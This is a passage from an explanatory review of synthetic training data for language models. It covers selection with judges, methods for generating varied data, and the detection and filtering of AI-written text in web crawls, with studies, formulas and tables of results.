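If the next model reproduced the accepted texts perfectly, all its output would pass the same threshold again, so the chatty share would stay at 47%. If the developer took the top 10% each time instead, the chatty share would fall from 29% to 20% in the second round and 15% in the third. But a threshold keeps more mediocre text. Quotas lower the average score by only about 0.05 points in this example, but the developer has to know which groups to protect. A quota for each topic, for instance, would not protect a dialect that is rare within every topic.

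*Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) scores documents on 11 aspects of language, knowledge, difficulty and information, combines the scores into uncorrelated dimensions, and selects the top documents on each dimension, without requiring fixed groups. A document with an average overall score can therefore qualify if it is strong on one dimension.

### Several judges

Using several judges can reduce the effect of any one judge's bias, but it may not preserve variety. Suppose one of two judges gives formal answers 1 and chatty answers 0, the other does the reverse, and both give a bland compromise 0.6. The compromise averages 0.6 and the other styles 0.5, so repeated selection by average score leaves only the compromise. Applying the judges one after the other has a similar effect. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, prove that when two such filters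 share some favorites, only those survive.

If the pipeline instead picks one judge at random for each selection, formal and chatty answers survive in equal shares and the compromise slowly disappears, given the scores above and large pools. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method preserves variety if the judges' preferences differ enough. If their preferences are too similar, the compromise wins anyway, as it would here if both judges gave it 0.7.

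They tested random selection on CIFAR-10, with each reward favoring one class of image. The table converts the entropy they report into the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy. A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) again means better images.

| Rewards used | Effective number of classes, out of ten | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| Two, chosen 30% and 70% of the time | 1.0 | 83.2 |
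| Two, chosen equally often | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| Five, chosen equally often | 5.4 | 35.9 |

In this experiment, using more rewards improved both variety and quality. But a judge consulted 30% of the time hardly increased variety, and even five rewards left the output far from an even mix of all ten classes. Selecting judges at random mainly protects outputs that at least one judge scores highly, so adding more judges that all score a dialect poorly won't preserve it.

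### Selecting for quality and variety together

A pipeline can also favor texts that differ from those already selected, but this needs some care because nonsense also differs from them. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) found that selecting for variety alone removed good and bad documents at equal rates. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using different combinations of quality and variety scores. Two measures of variety improved performance over quality scores alone, but a third reduced it.

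Strict variety requirements can also leave too little data. In one test in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a filter that rejected ideas too similar to earlier ones left only 197 examples, and a classifier trained on them performed poorly. Raising the permitted similarity from 0.85 to 0.90 solved the problem.

A developer who compares filters only on familiar tasks may miss the benefit of varied training data. Havrilla and colleagues found that, with the number of examples held fixed, selecting a more varied set of math problems gave no improvement over random selection on problems like the original ones. It did help on unfamiliar competition problems, particularly when the model could make many attempts.

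## Generating varied data

A filter can only choose among texts that a generator has already written, and generators repeat themselves. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that answers five requests for a joke about coffee with the same joke each time: the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. They also got identical coffee jokes from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. A developer who needs 10,000 different training examples therefore can't get them just by sending one prompt 10,000 times.

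### Why tuned models repeat themselves

A base model, which has only been pretrained, gives fairly varied answers. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers and usually train it further on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes work by Liu in which fine-tuning on example answers preserved variety and training on people's choices reduced it. After both steps, all the sampled answers had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Example answers can also cause repetition. The same paper cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's recurring stories about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

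Zhang and colleagues blame a typicality bias in the preferences themselves. When two answers are equally good, people tend to favor the more familiar one. In their model, the reward for an answer is its true quality r plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Standard preference training, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model, then gives

p(tuned) ∝ p(base)^γ · e^(r/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

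Suppose two jokes are equally funny, but the base model generates one twice as often as the other. If α/β is 5, then γ is 6, and the tuned model generates that joke 2^6, or 64, times as often.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias by comparing 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct. Raters found the more probable answer more helpful, and the fitted α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. But clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful, so part of this effect may not be bias. The estimate of α also uses the probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so the estimate gives little idea of how much sharpening to expect.

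Tuned models can often describe variety they fail to produce. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this gap to post-training. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared two ways of getting a model to reproduce the spread of human responses on nine tasks. Asking the model to state the whole distribution tended to be more accurate than collecting its answers one at a time.

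### Measuring variety

The simplest measures of variety count repeated words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-word sequences. "The cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain four two-word sequences, three of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.75. The compression ratio is the size of a text file divided by its size after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a higher ratio means less variety. Longer texts reuse more phrases, so both measures allow fair comparisons only between samples of similar size.

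Embedding spread, the average distance between the vectors (embeddings) of all pairs of texts, is meant to measure variety in meaning, but it can be misleading. A set with 50 copies of one joke and 50 copies of a completely different one has an average distance of about 0.5. So does a set of 100 different jokes in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5.

The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced, separates these cases by estimating the effective number of different texts. The researcher puts the similarities between n texts in an n-by-n table, divides every entry by n, and finds the table's eigenvalues, λ. The score is

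exp(−Σ λ log λ).

If two of three jokes are identical and the third is unrelated, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89. The score would be 1 if all three were identical and 3 if all were unrelated. In the example with 100 jokes, the set with only two different jokes scores 2, and the set with 100 different jokes scores about 19.

The Vendi score is only as good as its measure of similarity. Embeddings strongly reflect subject, so two math problems about trains may be rated as similar even if they require different methods. Gradient-based measures instead represent each example by its gradient, the direction in which training on it would change a model's parameters. Two differently worded problems then count as near duplicates if a model would learn the same thing from both. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung et al., 2025) combines gradients from a small model with the Vendi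 formula in a measure called G-Vendi.

### Sampling temperature

The easiest setting to change is the temperature, T. The model raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 47%, 33% and 19%.

Raising the sampling temperature makes unsuitable tokens more likely as well as unusual ones. If the chance of a nonsensical token rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the chance that a 500-token text contains none falls from 95% to 61%. The added variety may also be superficial. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) cites earlier work in which higher temperatures did not make texts more varied in their underlying patterns of words and parts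 of speech.

### Topics, attributes and personas

A developer can instead vary the prompt. A short program can combine 200 topics, ten formats and five reading levels into 10,000 prompts. Persona prompting does the same with descriptions of people. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Persona Hub, a collection of a billion personas drawn from web data. Each prompt combines a persona with a task, and the model returns, for example, a math problem or an instruction that such a person might write.

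*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1.07 million of these math problems scored 64.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, matching a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo. Persona prompts can evidently produce a large, useful dataset. To measure how much the personas contributed, researchers would have to compare it with an equally large set of problems that the same generator wrote without them.

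Personas can also match a known population instead of being as varied as possible. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) contains 6 million invented Americans whose characteristics follow the distributions in US Census data.

Kambhatla and colleagues measured how much variety personas add. Two human-written instruction sets had compression ratios of 2.47 and 2.58, while two persona-based sets had 2.84 and 3.20, so the persona sets were more repetitive. The researchers then gave models 100 creative-writing prompts with no persona, a detailed one ("a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy…") or a short one ("a PR manager").

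| Condition | Llama 3.3, 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Short persona | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Detailed persona | 2.71 | 2.27 |
| No persona, with a length limit | 2.57 | 2.29 |

These are again compression ratios, so lower values mean less repetition. Personas helped slightly, and adding details to them made almost no further difference. Asking Llama for answers about as long as human ones reduced repetition more than any persona did. Personas hardly changed an embedding-based measure of similarity.

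Personas that stand for whole groups can also fail to reproduce the disagreement within those groups. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) had a model repeatedly answer 193 survey questions as a member of each of ten groups, such as liberals, Germans and people over 30. On average, the model gave the same answer every time to about ten questions per group. Without a persona, the number was also ten. For models with a separately trained module for each group, it averaged 2.5.

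### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling prompts a model for several answers with their probabilities, for instance "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities". It relies on the finding that tuned models can describe more variety than they produce. Zhang and colleagues argue that preference training narrows the answer to each kind of prompt separately. In their account, a request for a joke typically gets one famous joke, while the typical answer to a request for a distribution of jokes contains several. A developer can ask for less typical answers by setting a limit in the prompt, such as probabilities below 0.01.

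The researchers compared this prompt with one asking for a single answer and one asking for a plain list of five. They measured variety by embedding spread, averaged over several models. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition-style math problems with each prompt, Qwen3-32B solved them, and a 4-billion-parameter student model trained on the solutions. The student's accuracy before this training was 40.7%.

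| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes | Student's math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 | 34.5% |
| List of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 | 42.1% |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 | 45.5% |

Training on problems requested one at a time made the student worse, but training on problems requested as a list, with or without probabilities, improved it. Asking for a list without probabilities accounted for about 90% of the added variety in jokes, 65% in poems and 60% in stories. Human raters also found jokes much more varied when requested as a list, but they saw little difference in stories unless the prompt also asked for probabilities.

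*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from the probabilities. On simple questions with many right answers, asking GPT-4o for all the answers gave a coverage of 92.8% within 100 answers. Adding probabilities to the same prompt lowered this to 87.2%, but for an 8-billion-parameter Llama it raised coverage slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%. A list is therefore a sensible first choice, and a developer can test whether probabilities improve it on their own task. However, Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality declined when they asked for too many answers at once, so for creative writing and math problems they asked for five at a time and repeated the request.

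### Rewriting human documents

In all these methods the generator still decides what to write about, within whatever limits the prompt sets. In rewriting, each prompt contains a different human document, and the generator mainly decides how to express it. The distribution of the output is

p(new text) = Σ p(document) · p(new text | document),

where the sum runs over all human documents. The first factor comes from people, so subjects keep roughly the frequency they have in human writing.

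Suppose one web page in 1,000 describes a certain rare disease. A model that chooses its own subjects might write about the disease once in 5,000 texts. A model that rewrites every page will encounter it once in 1,000. If it drops the disease from a tenth of those pages, the new corpus will mention it about once in 1,100 texts. The loss does not grow if every later round also starts from the original pages. If each round instead rewrote the previous round's output and lost another tenth of the mentions, only about 35% would remain after ten rounds.

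*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) established rewriting web pages as a way to produce pretraining data, with a method called WRAP. A language model rewrote pages from C4, a noisy web crawl, in several styles, including a Wikipedia style and a question-and-answer format. Training on the originals and rewrites together was about three times as fast as training on the originals alone. For Nemotron-CC, Nvidia adapted the rewriting task to each page's quality. Its model turned poor pages into clean, encyclopedic prose and good pages into questions and answers, condensed versions and lists of facts. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, used a wider range of rewriting methods and reported training up to 7.7 times as fast as on ordinary web text.

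The technical report for Kimi K2 (2025), a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares training on original text, a single rewrite and several different rewrites. Moonshot used the same knowledge-rich text in each case and tested the results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8% after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over a single rewrite, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewrites. Rewriting the text once produced most of the gain, and varying the rewrites added 1.5 points.

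Rewriting a page ten times adds no facts about the world unless the rewriter supplies them, and those may be wrong. A model asked for a tutorial or an explanation will fill in missing steps and reasons from its own knowledge. The Kimi K2 team checked that each rewrite agreed in meaning with its source, but such a check can miss a changed date or a dropped exception.

Rewriting also removes many features of human writing. When a model turns a forum post into a tutorial, for example, slang, dialect, digressions and expressions of doubt tend to disappear. This is one reason to keep the originals in the mixture, apart from the question of what share of rewrites works best.

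### Editing a few tokens

In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) edit human text but leave most of it in place. A language model computes the probability of each token in a document given the tokens before it. Where this probability is 99% or more, the method draws a new token from the model's distribution. It keeps all other tokens, including the surprising ones, which carry most of the information. For linear regression, the researchers prove that error stays below a finite limit when the amount of editing shrinks over generations.

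The method is safe largely because it changes little of the text. If a token has a probability of at least 99%, ordinary sampling will return that token at least 99% of the time. The edited text is therefore nearly identical to the human text, and a model trained on it should perform about as well as one trained on the original.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) used token editing as a comparison method in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*. After five rounds, its average score on four reasoning tests was within 0.3 points of training on the human data alone, for all five models. Token editing avoids damage but can't make up for a lack of human text.

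### Using several generators

Different models write differently, so a dataset from several of them may be more varied than one from a single model. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) tested this with Dolly, a set of about 15,000 requests and answers written by people. The study created versions of Dolly with model-written answers, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 students on each.

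The models' answers were less varied in word choice than the human ones, and their vocabulary grew more slowly. Based on fitted growth curves, a million tokens of human answers would contain about 64,000 different words, compared with about 43,000 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Embedding spread differed only slightly, at 0.97 for people and 0.95 for models.

The next table gives the students' perplexity on held-out human answers, with generators of about the same size as the student. Lower is better.

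| Source of the training answers | 8B student | 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| The student's own original model | 11.04 | 5.86 |
| Four models from different developers | 6.88 | 4.42 |
| People | 4.34 | 3.68 |

With four generators, both students became better at predicting human text, although human answers worked best. But the experiment changed two things at once. The single generator was always a Llama, the students' own family, and in the table it was the student itself before fine-tuning. A student may gain from any outside source, even just one. Training the students on answers from Qwen alone or Gemma alone would show whether the number of generators matters. (Developers may also use several teachers to avoid passing on one model's traits, which is a separate purpose.)

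### Ignoring tokens the model already predicts

Developers can also change how the model learns instead of changing the data. In ordinary training, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. In *ForTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) propose truncated cross-entropy, which sets the loss to zero when p is above a threshold, usually 0.9. Zhu and colleagues resample the same kind of high-probability tokens. Models give unusually high probabilities to their own text, so truncation reduces the influence of that text without anyone having to identify it.

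For a bell curve, the equivalent step is to refit the curve only to points away from the center, which widens it and can offset the narrowing from repeated sampling. In a simulation, a threshold of 0.85 for selecting these points substantially delayed the loss of variance, but at 0.80 the variance could grow without limit.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested the method on Llama and Gemma models with about a billion parameters. At each of six stages, the latest model regenerated all the earlier text and the researchers added a same-sized portion of new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. They tested recall of facts by having the model choose between a true and a false continuation of a passage, so guessing would score 50%. They defined failure as accuracy below 75% on the oldest portion of text. Llama failed between the first and second rounds of regeneration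 with ordinary training, and after three rounds with truncation.

This is the source of the claim that the method tolerates over 2.3 times as much synthetic data. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026), a news article on the study's publication in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, describes the method as tolerating a higher proportion of synthetic data. But in the preprint, the 2.3 figure measures a delay on one test with one model, and the preprint's conclusion gives 1.7 instead.

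Gains were smaller on the broader benchmarks. On Wikipedia text, truncation raised Llama's average score from 65.9% to 67.8% before any synthetic data was added, and from 59.4% to 61.1% after the last stage. Most of the benefit therefore seems to be a general improvement in training rather than protection against synthetic data. The exception is recall of facts, where the advantage grew from 0.8 to 2.2 points.

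The method may also work less well on a real web crawl, which contains text from many models, because a confidence threshold will catch less of other models' text than of the model's own. In Schaffelder and Gatt's data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had a median perplexity of 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on those of other small models and 7.0 on human answers.

### Rank-based noise in instruction tuning

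Luo and colleagues change the sampling of new instructions instead of the training loss. They multiply each token's probability by its rank raised to a power α, then rescale. With α equal to 1, tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% get weights of 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2 and 0.1 × 3, which rescale to 40%, 40% and 20%. They call this noise injection, although the adjustment itself is not random.

The rank adjustment is one part of a larger method, KITE, which responds to uneven collapse across skills. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on accumulated synthetic math problems, it got better at skills where it was already strong, such as problems about money, and worse at weak ones, such as algebra. KITE therefore uses the model's mistakes to estimate which skills are weak, then prompts the model to write new questions about them, using the rank adjustment. It keeps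 questions on which the model's own answers disagree moderately, and GPT-5 mini supplies verified answers for training.

After five rounds, the five models' average scores were 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than with the human data alone. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, removing the rank adjustment lowered the average from 45.2% to 44.9%, which may be within the variation between runs. Removing the focus on weak skills lowered it to 43.2%. In this experiment, the choice of subject mattered much more than variety in wording. Some of the gain also comes from distilling a stronger model, because GPT-5 mini provides the answers.

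### Does variety produce better students?

Variety in wording does not reliably predict what a student model will learn. Luo and colleagues found that a higher sampling temperature made instructions look more varied but did not reliably improve training. When they repeatedly trained a model on Wikipedia-style text sampled at temperature 1, its perplexity on real articles rose with every generation, but it stayed stable with KITE's sampling.

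Training data can also improve a student model without making its output more varied by the usual measures. Schaffelder and Gatt's small student predicted human text much better after training on data from four generators than from one. The embedding spread of its answers was slightly lower, though (0.953 compared with 0.957), so a developer who chose between the datasets by that measure would have picked the worse one.

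The math results for Verbalized Sampling are more encouraging, since the prompts that produced more varied writing also produced better student models. They don't prove that variety was the cause, because the prompts may also have changed how hard the problems were or how many were well formed.

Jung and colleagues carried out more than 300 training runs on math and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, controlling for the amount and quality of data. G-Vendi, a measure of variety, had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with accuracy on unfamiliar tests, higher than the other measures they tried. To guide generation, they then grouped new problems by their gradients and kept those in sparsely filled groups.

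## Detecting AI-written text and removing it from web crawls

Developers can try to detect the AI-written text that web crawls collect by accident and remove it before training. How well this works depends on how much of the crawl is AI-written and on the detector's error rates.

### How much of the web is AI-written

Most estimates start from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of the web about once a month and supplies much of the text for pretraining. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots and scored them with Open Pangram, a freely available detector. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. However, only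 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew warns that these are not a random subset of the web.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used mainly the same detector but got much higher estimates. They analyzed 5.1 million pages in all languages and estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. For English pages alone, the estimate was 33%, more than three times Pew's figure. Unlike Pew, they corrected for detector errors by treating nearly all flags on pages from before 2022 as false alarms and using labeled test sets to estimate how much AI text the detector misses.

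This correction explains only a small part of the gap. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it catches 72% of AI text, as it did on one benchmark, a flagged share of 10% implies a true share of about 13%. The rest of the gap probably comes from different cutoffs and pages. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excludes about 42% of the archive.

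Other studies count new text or whole websites. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages from the Internet Archive and scored each page's longest paragraph with a commercial version of Pangram. The marketing firm Graphite, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, averaged the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 dated articles. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, counted websites on which AI had written most of the prose.

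| Study | What it counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| He and Govindan | English websites with at least 15 pages of prose | January to July 2026 | 21% |
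| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | Newly published English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

Graphite finds that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that the AI share of all pages has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 before. Both can be true, because the share across all pages keeps rising as new pages join or replace old ones. AI text appears on about 30% of .com pages but 6% of .edu and .gov pages, and it is more than twice as common on the least-linked domains as on the most-linked.

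None of these studies measures what share of training tokens is AI-written. If 24% of pages are AI-written and those pages are twice as long as human pages, they contain 39% of the tokens, or 14% if they are half as long. Developers also pool many snapshots, and at the growth rates above, a collection with equal numbers of pages from every snapshot between 2019 and August 2026 would be only about 6% AI-written. Filtering, removing duplicates and repeating favored sources would then change the share again.

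### How detectors work

A trained classifier learns from labeled examples of human and AI text. Open Pangram, for instance, is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to score each text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). Classifiers can pick up subtle patterns, but they can also learn incidental features of their training data. For example, *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks* (2025) describes a classifier with 99.9% accuracy that recognized only 12.1% of human texts as human after researchers altered them to mislead it.

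Likelihood-based detectors need no labeled examples, except to set a cutoff. They rely on the fact that text from one language model tends to look unusually probable to others. DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and measures how much its probability falls. Binoculars calculates a ratio,

perplexity / cross-perplexity,

where the cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model finds another model's predictions for the same passage. Dividing by it adjusts for passages that are hard to predict whoever wrote them, and a low ratio suggests AI. But famous human texts also look probable, because models have memorized them. He and Govindan found that their Binoculars-based system flagged a website that hosts the Bible.

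Improvements to these methods may not carry over to better generators. *When Less is More* (2026) found that scoring only some of the tokens in a passage improved detection of text from weak models, but not of text from GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o.

Combining detector scores from several pages of a website reduces errors. A method by He and Govindan runs Binoculars on 15 pages per website and passes the spread of scores to a simple classifier. They tested it on human websites from 2014 and on copies in which a language model had replaced the main text. With one page per site, the system wrongly flagged 0.70% of human sites and missed 15.2% of AI sites. With 15 pages, these rates fell to 0.12% and 1.5%. But only 9% of the sites they sampled from Common Crawl had 15 usable pages.

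A corpus-level screen doesn't classify individual documents at all. SynthSentry, the system that Myakala and colleagues built, takes three measurements of a corpus or a section of one: the range of its vocabulary, how steeply the frequency of word sequences falls from common to rare ones, and how much three small language models disagree about how probable the text is. It then calculates the distance from a reference sample of older human text,

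s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)],

where f is the list of measurements, μ is their average in the reference sample, and Σ describes how they vary together. If the measurements are uncorrelated and lie 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from their averages, then s is 3. A high score means that the text is unusual, not necessarily that a model wrote it. In one test on deliberately repetitive text, vocabulary alone ranked the level of contamination slightly better than the combined score did, with a rank correlation of 0.97 compared with 0.93.

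### What detector errors do to a corpus

Let π be the share of AI text in a crawl, d the share of AI text that the detector catches, and h the share of human text that it flags. After the developer removes everything flagged, the share of AI text is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − h)].

The first three rows of the table use round numbers. The last three use Visokay and colleagues' estimates for Open Pangram, except for the 1% false-alarm rate for non-English pages, which is the target they set on test data, not a measurement on the web.

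| Text | AI share before | AI text caught | Human text flagged | AI share after | Human share of removed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent crawl, strong detector | 35% | 99% | 1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Recent crawl, weaker detector | 35% | 70% | 1% | 14% | 3% |
| Old archive, strong detector | 1% | 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 50% |
| English-only pages | 33% | 72% | 4.5% | 13% | 11% |
| Bilingual pages (English and another language) | 20% | 72% | 28.5% | 9% | 61% |
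| Non-English pages | 17% | 36% | 1% | 12% | 12% |

A strong detector leaves little AI text in a recent crawl, while a weaker one leaves a substantial amount. In an archive with very little AI text, half of what even the strong detector removes is human writing, so selecting text by date may work better there.

Developers can adjust how readily a detector flags text as AI-written, but reducing false alarms makes it miss more AI text, and vice versa. On RAID, a large benchmark, lowering the false-alarm rate of the Binoculars detector from 5% to 1% raised the share of AI text it missed from 20% to 27%, according to figures that He and Govindan cite.

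Cost also limits the choice of detector. Visokay and colleagues processed about 30 texts a second with Open Pangram. An average Common Crawl snapshot has 1.59 billion pages long enough to score. Scoring them at that speed would take about 20 months, or one day with about 600 copies of the system, which a large developer could afford. A commercial detector would be better at catching text from the newest models, but He and Govindan estimate that using one in their system would cost more than 300 times as much.

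### Tests of detection as a defense

In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million) on Wikipedia text. They first tested the models without a defense, training each generation on continuations that the previous one had written. The amount of degradation depended heavily on the sampling method. After nine generations of beam search, which Shumailov and colleagues used in the OPT-125M experiment, SmolLM2's perplexity had risen from 13.4 to 88.9. With ordinary sampling at temperature 1, it rose only to 14.8. GPT-2's perplexity doubled even with ordinary sampling, from 29.3 to 58.6.

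They then mixed human and synthetic text without labels and trained a classifier to estimate the probability q that a model wrote each text. Instead of deleting suspect texts, they sampled the training set with weights

w = (1 − q)^b / Σ(1 − q)^b,

where the sum runs over all texts and b controls how strongly the weights favor human writing. If one text has a 20% chance of being AI-written and another 60%, the first is twice as likely to enter the training set when b is 1, and four times as likely when b is 2. The training set was 50% larger than the original pool, and no text could appear more than ten times.

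When the pool held equal amounts of human and synthetic text, models trained on all of it got worse over nine generations, but models trained on the weighted samples did not. After the ninth generation, GPT-2's perplexity was 26% lower with weighting than with training on the whole pool when the models sampled at temperature 1. The reduction was 1.5% to 4.5% in the other three combinations of model and sampling method.

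Training on the weighted samples also worked better than training on the human text alone, which is all that a perfect detector would have left. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. But the weighted training set was about three times as large as the human portion of the pool, so extra training may account for some of the gain.

These conditions made detection fairly easy. GPT-2 and SmolLM2 are small, and without the defense their output became easier to detect as it deteriorated. The classifier was 95% accurate on text from familiar domains and models, but 86% accurate on unfamiliar domains with text from GPT-4.

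Myakala and colleagues tested removal on a much smaller scale. They put eight invented facts into a small corpus that was 70% synthetic, divided it into 37 sections, and removed the sections with the highest SynthSentry scores. They then fine-tuned a small model on the rest and tested whether it could recall the facts. With nothing removed, the model recalled all eight facts in one version of the test and seven in the other, so contamination had caused little or no loss that filtering could repair. Removing up to 60% of the sections made no difference. When they removed 75%, recall fell to six and five facts respectively, because the filter had started deleting the documents that contained the facts.

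This result shows that it is risky to remove a fixed share of the highest-scoring text without knowing how much is synthetic. It doesn't show that contamination is harmless, because the corpus was so small that the model saw each fact often enough to memorize it.

In practice, many developers share the same web, so one developer's filter doesn't stop others from releasing models that add more AI text. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, models this as an epidemic that passes back and forth between models and data. Contamination persists if

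R₀ = √{β₁β₂ / [(γ₁ + μ₁)(γ₂ + μ₂)]}

is above 1. The β terms are the monthly rates at which models contaminate data and data contaminate models. The γ terms are the rates at which developers clean data and retrain models, and the μ terms are the rates at which old data and models go out of use. Of these, the rate of cleaning data has the most influence on R₀.

In the main scenario, R₀ is 2.62 and the cleaning rate is about 0.1 per month. All else equal, the cleaning rate would have to rise to about 0.8 per month to bring R₀ below 1. These figures are only illustrative because the inputs are rough assumptions, but they suggest that detection would have to be accurate and widespread to stop the cycle.

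### Whose writing a filter removes

Detectors falsely flag some writers' work more often than others'. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages. Visokay and colleagues also found that false alarms cluster within domains, which suggests that page templates often trigger them. A filter may therefore remove most of one human-written website while leaving another untouched, and the overall error rate would not show this.

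Detectors can also wrongly flag repetitive professional writing. With a simple cutoff meant to flag 5% of clean text, SynthSentry flagged 21% of legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents. Myakala and colleagues brought the rates close to 5% by using a separate sample of clean text to set the cutoff for each field. Most of their test documents came from templates, though, so the method still needs testing on real contracts and medical notes.

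In many languages, the main problem is that detectors miss AI text. Open Pangram detected 36% of the non-English AI text in a benchmark, while a commercial version detected 71%. More than half of the non-English pages that Visokay and colleagues sampled were in languages absent from their test data, so the error rates for those languages are unknown.

A filter that correctly detects AI-written text may still exclude people whose writing a developer wants to keep. Dolezal and colleagues point out that AI can help non-native speakers and people with limited literacy take part in online discussion. If these writers use AI to correct their grammar, a strict filter will remove their ideas along with the corrections.

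Detectors also differ in how they classify text that people and models wrote together. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors on 258 English texts that people had written with current models, with the models typically producing 77% of the tokens. Open Pangram flagged 94% of these texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. He and Govindan chose Binoculars partly because they didn't want to count human text polished by a model as AI text. The choice of detector therefore affects which kinds of writing remain in a filtered corpus.

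A detector's result on a single text is weaker evidence than its average result over many texts. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. The author denied using AI, and Visokay and colleagues reported no conclusive finding when they wrote.

### Detecting text from new models

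Commercial detectors can still identify text from some recent models. Graphite generated 2,000 articles with each of three models and measured how many the detectors misclassified as human-written.

| Detector | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.35% | 3.50% | 0.35% | 1.84% |
| Copyleaks | 0.40% | 4.90% | 0.60% | 1.84% |
| GPTZero | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 1.36% |

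No human edited these articles, and all three models that wrote them now have successors. A detector that works on one generation of models may fail on a newer or older one. In tests by Dolezal and colleagues, Pangram worked well on text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o but failed to detect text from two OpenAI models that predate chatbots. Formatting can also affect detection. Binoculars caught all the GPT-4o passages in plain text but only 89% when the researchers embedded them in a web page's code.

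A developer has to retest a detector on fresh samples of both AI and human text whenever popular models change. Watermarks, which are signals embedded in text as a model generates it, could make detection easier, but only for models whose developers add them.

### Authorship or quality

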